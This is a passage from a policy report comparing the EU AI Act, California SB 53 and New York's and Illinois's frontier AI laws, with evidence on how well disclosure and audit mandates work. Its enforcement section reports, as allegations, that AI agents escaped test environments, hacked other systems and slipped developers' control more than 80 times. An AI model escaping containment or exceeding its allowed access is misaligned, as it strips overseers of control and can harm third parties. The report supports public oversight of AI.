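| Start | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 |
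| Companies covered | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as California | Much the same as California |
| What they owe | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a training summary; above the threshold, also risk assessments and incident reports | A safety framework, a report on each new model, summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports | A safety framework, incident reports and registration details | A safety framework, incident reports, registration details and an annual independent audit |
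| To whom | The Commission's AI Office, businesses that build on the model and, for the training summary, the public | The public, and the Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal use | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The public, and two state agencies for incidents |
| When | Before release, on request, and "without undue delay" after a serious incident | At release; every three months for internal use, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule; within 15 days of discovering an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours of an incident | Within 72 hours of an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
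| Who checks | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, and nobody routinely checks the rest | The new office and the Attorney General | An independent auditor and the Attorney General |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

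The three state laws cover only catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. None of the three laws would cover a hiring tool that unfairly rejected a million applicants.

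The AI Act covers many more companies than California's law. Commission guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. That is a thousandth of California's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would trigger the EU's extra duties but would not count as a frontier model in California. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition, and must consider whether outsiders could verify which companies it covers.

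### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act sets out duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to convince the Commission in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

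The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office a report on each such model by the time it goes on the market. The report must cover at least four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatory must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one that has already passed or no qualified evaluator is available. After an incident, a signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death.

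Most of this information goes only to the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The EU's system therefore depends on officials having the time and skill to read what they receive, while California's depends more on journalists, researchers and rivals reading what companies publish.

### How the state laws changed

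Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. The amendments brought it closer to SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power, which narrowed the group with the heaviest duties. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

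DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write rules as well as enforce them. It could, for instance, prescribe a standard table for test results without waiting for a new law. California's SB 53, by contrast, lets the Office of Emergency Services make regulations only on whether a company may follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's.

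Illinois went further by requiring an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York makes developers submit their compliance programmes to independent auditors. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the auditor checks whether a company has kept to its own standards. A developer that promised very little could therefore pass easily.

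Even so, such an audit would catch things that outsiders cannot. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's system cards with its published framework, as anyone can, and noticed that the cards lacked the promised risk tiers. But checking whether a company monitors its own agents as it says it does requires access to internal records. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, so the doubts about METR and Accenture apply here too.

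### The federal threat to state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, because that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. Moses (2026) expects a Justice Department task force to resist any binding safety requirement that California adopts, according to the forum post *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

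Congress could do more damage to the state laws by passing the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that, according to Newsweek, would override state and local laws specifically regulating AI model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026, so all three state laws still stood. If Congress passed it in 2027, the New York and Illinois laws could lose much of their force within months of taking effect, and the first audit under the Illinois law might not happen until after the three years ended.

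### "Trust but verify" in practice

Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 to put into law the recommendations that Bommasani and colleagues made to California's governor, as he announced in July 2025 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The bill lets each company design its own safety practices but requires it to disclose and follow them.

Suppose a developer's framework promises stronger safeguards for any model that completes more than 80 of 200 hacking tasks. SB 53 lets the developer choose that number, but requires it to publish how it sets such limits, summarise each new model's results by the time of release, and follow its own framework. If the model completed 100 tasks and the developer released it without the promised safeguards, the Attorney General could sue. The Attorney General could also sue if the developer announced that the model had completed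 only 60, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of this design in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that companies hold much of the expertise, and that AI changes so fast that a detailed rule could soon be useless. In their view, disclosure gives lawmakers evidence for better rules later, while the government's power to check companies' claims keeps the companies honest.

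The law relies more on trust than on verification. A committee analysis from the California Assembly shows that an earlier draft required annual third-party audits from 2030, which would have given the auditing industry time to grow. Under the final text, developers must instead describe their approach to using outside evaluators and report how far those evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that it used none. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, other late changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made companies' assessments of risk from internal use confidential. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

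SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a basic report on each new frontier model, but its section on fines covers only large developers, a gap that has attracted less attention. A start-up with little revenue that trained a model above the threshold would have to publish the report but could not be fined under SB 53 for failing to do so.

Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a first step. They say California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It also needs more organisations that can test models competently, better information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that automates AI research. These are large gaps for a law that had been in force for ten months. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency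 Services. Their range of experience is valuable, but these ties are relevant when weighing the report's recommendation to trust companies to design their own practices.

California has begun to fill some of the gaps. Moses notes that AB 1405's register of AI evaluators starts only in 2029, and that SB 813 provides for government-approved auditors whom companies may choose to hire. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November whether verification should become compulsory.

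### Enforcement so far

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, restrict a model's sale and impose fines. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. By mid-October, the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month.

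The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts the incidents. A formal investigation would test that argument. If they are right, the EU's incident deadlines would not cover some of the most serious incidents of the year, because they happened during testing.

According to CBS News, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is relying on its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which does not require companies to publish anything about their models but allows the FTC to hold them accountable for what they do publish.

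California has moved furthest. Its Justice Department announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. At the end of September, the department served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued the company on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

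California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, when it had ignored or missed signs that they were escaping. He also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI had recently admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

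The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, so the state's case may still involve SB 53. If a court finds a public nuisance, it can order the company to remove the danger, a remedy SB 53 does not provide. No fine under SB 53 had become public by early December.

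The figure of 80 incidents is the most useful evidence so far about how well SB 53 works. The Hugging Face attack showed that a model can escape its developer's control without triggering the law's duty to report. If the complaint is accurate, California learned from an investigation about dozens of incidents that the law did not require anyone to report. Illinois's shorter 72-hour deadline would not have helped, because it applies only to incidents that must be reported.

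Only the Attorney General can seek fines under SB 53, so private groups are also looking for another legal route. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They seek a court order under the same unfair competition law that the state relies on.

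### The enforcement gap

None of these cases shows whether compulsory disclosure changes how companies behave. The frontier laws are too new for anyone to have compared conduct before and after, so the best evidence comes from older mandates. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* identifies two ways a mandate can fail even when it requires the right information. There is an enforcement gap when a law requires disclosures without adequate checks to make companies provide them accurately, and an impact gap when the disclosed information leads to no real change in what companies do or what the public understands.

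Shen and colleagues illustrate the enforcement gap with American food labels, which many people propose as a model for AI. Packaged food has had to carry a standard nutrition label since 1994. An inspector can collect 12 packs from different cases and send them to a laboratory, and the label fails if the product contains more than 120% of the declared calories, sugar or sodium. AI disclosures have no equivalent of this fixed method and margin. Even though food labels can be tested this way, the US Government Accountability Office found in 2008 that the food regulator's oversight had not kept pace with the number of companies, and that it had little assurance that they complied.

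New York City has run a closer experiment. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers who use automated tools to screen job candidates to obtain an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of it and tell candidates about the tool. The audit calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of the women who apply and 40% of the men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The city sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a low ratio could comply by posting it, but this would give rejected candidates evidence for a discrimination claim under other laws.

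*Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, examined 391 employers. Student investigators searched the employers' websites as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the other 373 employers broke the law. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that a manager's involvement takes its tool outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the absence of an audit is not evidence of a violation.

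The state's Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city agency responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. People rejected by software rarely know that the software was responsible, so this approach was always likely to produce very few complaints. The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

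If a regulator catches only one violation in 17, a fine must be more than 17 times what a company gains from the violation to make breaking the law unprofitable on average. At that rate of detection, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would deter only violations worth less than about $59,000 to the developer. Bad publicity is a further deterrent, and frontier developers attract far more scrutiny than New York employers. But avoiding a two-week delay to a major product could easily be worth more than $59,000.

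The frontier laws share the weakness that Wright and colleagues found. Only the developer knows for certain how much computing power it used, whether an update "substantially" modified a model, or whether an incident was serious enough to report. When a developer reports nothing for a quarter, the state cannot tell whether it had nothing to report or concealed something. Unannounced checks, protected employees and evaluators who work inside the company can reveal some of this concealment.

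### The impact gap

Some mandates have nevertheless changed behaviour. From 2006, American food labels had to state how much trans fat a product contained. Government scientists later found that the level of trans fats in white adults' blood fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009. Labels do not explain the whole decline, because some cities restricted trans fats and newspapers publicised the danger in those years. But many manufacturers changed their recipes before they had to print a high trans fat figure.

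Siyi Shangguan and colleagues' 2019 review of 60 studies suggests that this is typical. Food labels cut the calories people consumed by about 7%, but cut the artificial trans fat in products by about 64%. A disclosure may therefore work even if hardly anyone reads it, provided the company cares about the number it discloses and knows how to improve it.

The Los Angeles hygiene grades described earlier also had an effect. Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose after restaurants had to display their grades, and that diners began to respond to the grades. Restaurants with an A gained about 5.7% in revenue, while those with a C lost about 1%. This is good evidence that restaurants and diners reacted, but it is not clear that fewer people fell ill, because a re-analysis did not support the claimed fall in hospital admissions.

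Grade inflation can also make grades less useful. Daniel Ho, who led that re-analysis, had found in an earlier study that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so the grades did little to help diners choose. Inspectors can avoid arguments with owners by rounding a B up to an A. AI auditors would have even more reason to be generous if developers hired and paid them.

The evidence of a benefit is firmer for drinking water. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to give customers an annual report on contaminants and violations, and the larger ones had to mail it to them. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead compared suppliers in Massachusetts and found in 2008 that direct mailing reduced violations by 30% to 44%. Households could not switch suppliers, so competition does not explain the improvement. Suppliers may have wanted to avoid complaints and political trouble. The finding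 is encouraging for people like CK, who cannot choose which company scores them.

The hygiene and water rules differ from New York's hiring law in ways more important than their subject. A health inspector grades the restaurant, whereas an employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit. Anyone can see that a restaurant's card is missing from the window, but a missing audit on an employer's website could mean several things. Diners also see the card as they choose where to eat, and the owner knows how to clean the kitchen to improve the grade. A job candidate who finds an impact ratio of 0.75 can do little with it before applying.

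Frontier disclosures fall somewhere between the two. The public can see whether a new model has a system card, so a company cannot easily skip publishing one. But companies usually grade themselves, each uses its own tests, and nobody yet knows how to fix some of the faults the tests reveal. The action cycle described earlier would work best where a developer has a known remedy, such as better monitoring of internal agents or a rule about who must stop a test.

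### Symbolic compliance or a record for later

Critics think many disclosure laws create only the appearance of control. Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, cited by Shen and colleagues, argue that most people find the large volume of mandatory information neither comprehensible nor useful. Monika Zalnieriute describes a worse version, "transparency-washing", in which technology companies use disclosure to give an illusion of substantive change. The bland postings under California's AB 2013 fit that description. Moses similarly argues that frontier developers' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and omit important incidents.

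Defenders of disclosure laws reply that a record has value even if nobody acts on it immediately. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, because it holds developers to their safety commitments. A broken commitment is easier to prove if the commitment was written and dated. SB 53 also requires developers to keep redacted information for five years, so an investigator could later compare what a company published with what it knew.

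California's case against OpenAI gives defenders of disclosure laws some support. Because OpenAI had described its safeguards publicly, the state could accuse it of misleading people. But OpenAI made many of these statements before any law required them, and the state is relying on laws much older than SB 53. The case therefore shows that a public record helps enforcement, but it is weaker evidence that a new mandate was needed to create one.

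If written promises can lead to fines, as the defenders argue, a cautious lawyer will advise a company to promise less. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Zhu found that companies rarely make clear that a change weakens their framework, so readers could miss it. An Illinois auditor would then measure the company against the weaker promise. The EU's Code limits this problem by specifying which dangers a signatory must assess and when it must bring in outsiders, which gives every framework some minimum content. State laws that rely on companies' own standards need a similar minimum, or the most candid developers will carry the greatest legal risk.

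California could find out how symbolic its law has become without waiting for Congress or for Illinois's first audits. The Attorney General could ask each large developer for the unredacted version of one published report and the test records behind it, then compare them. The state might have to sue to get these documents if OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas as the complaint describes.
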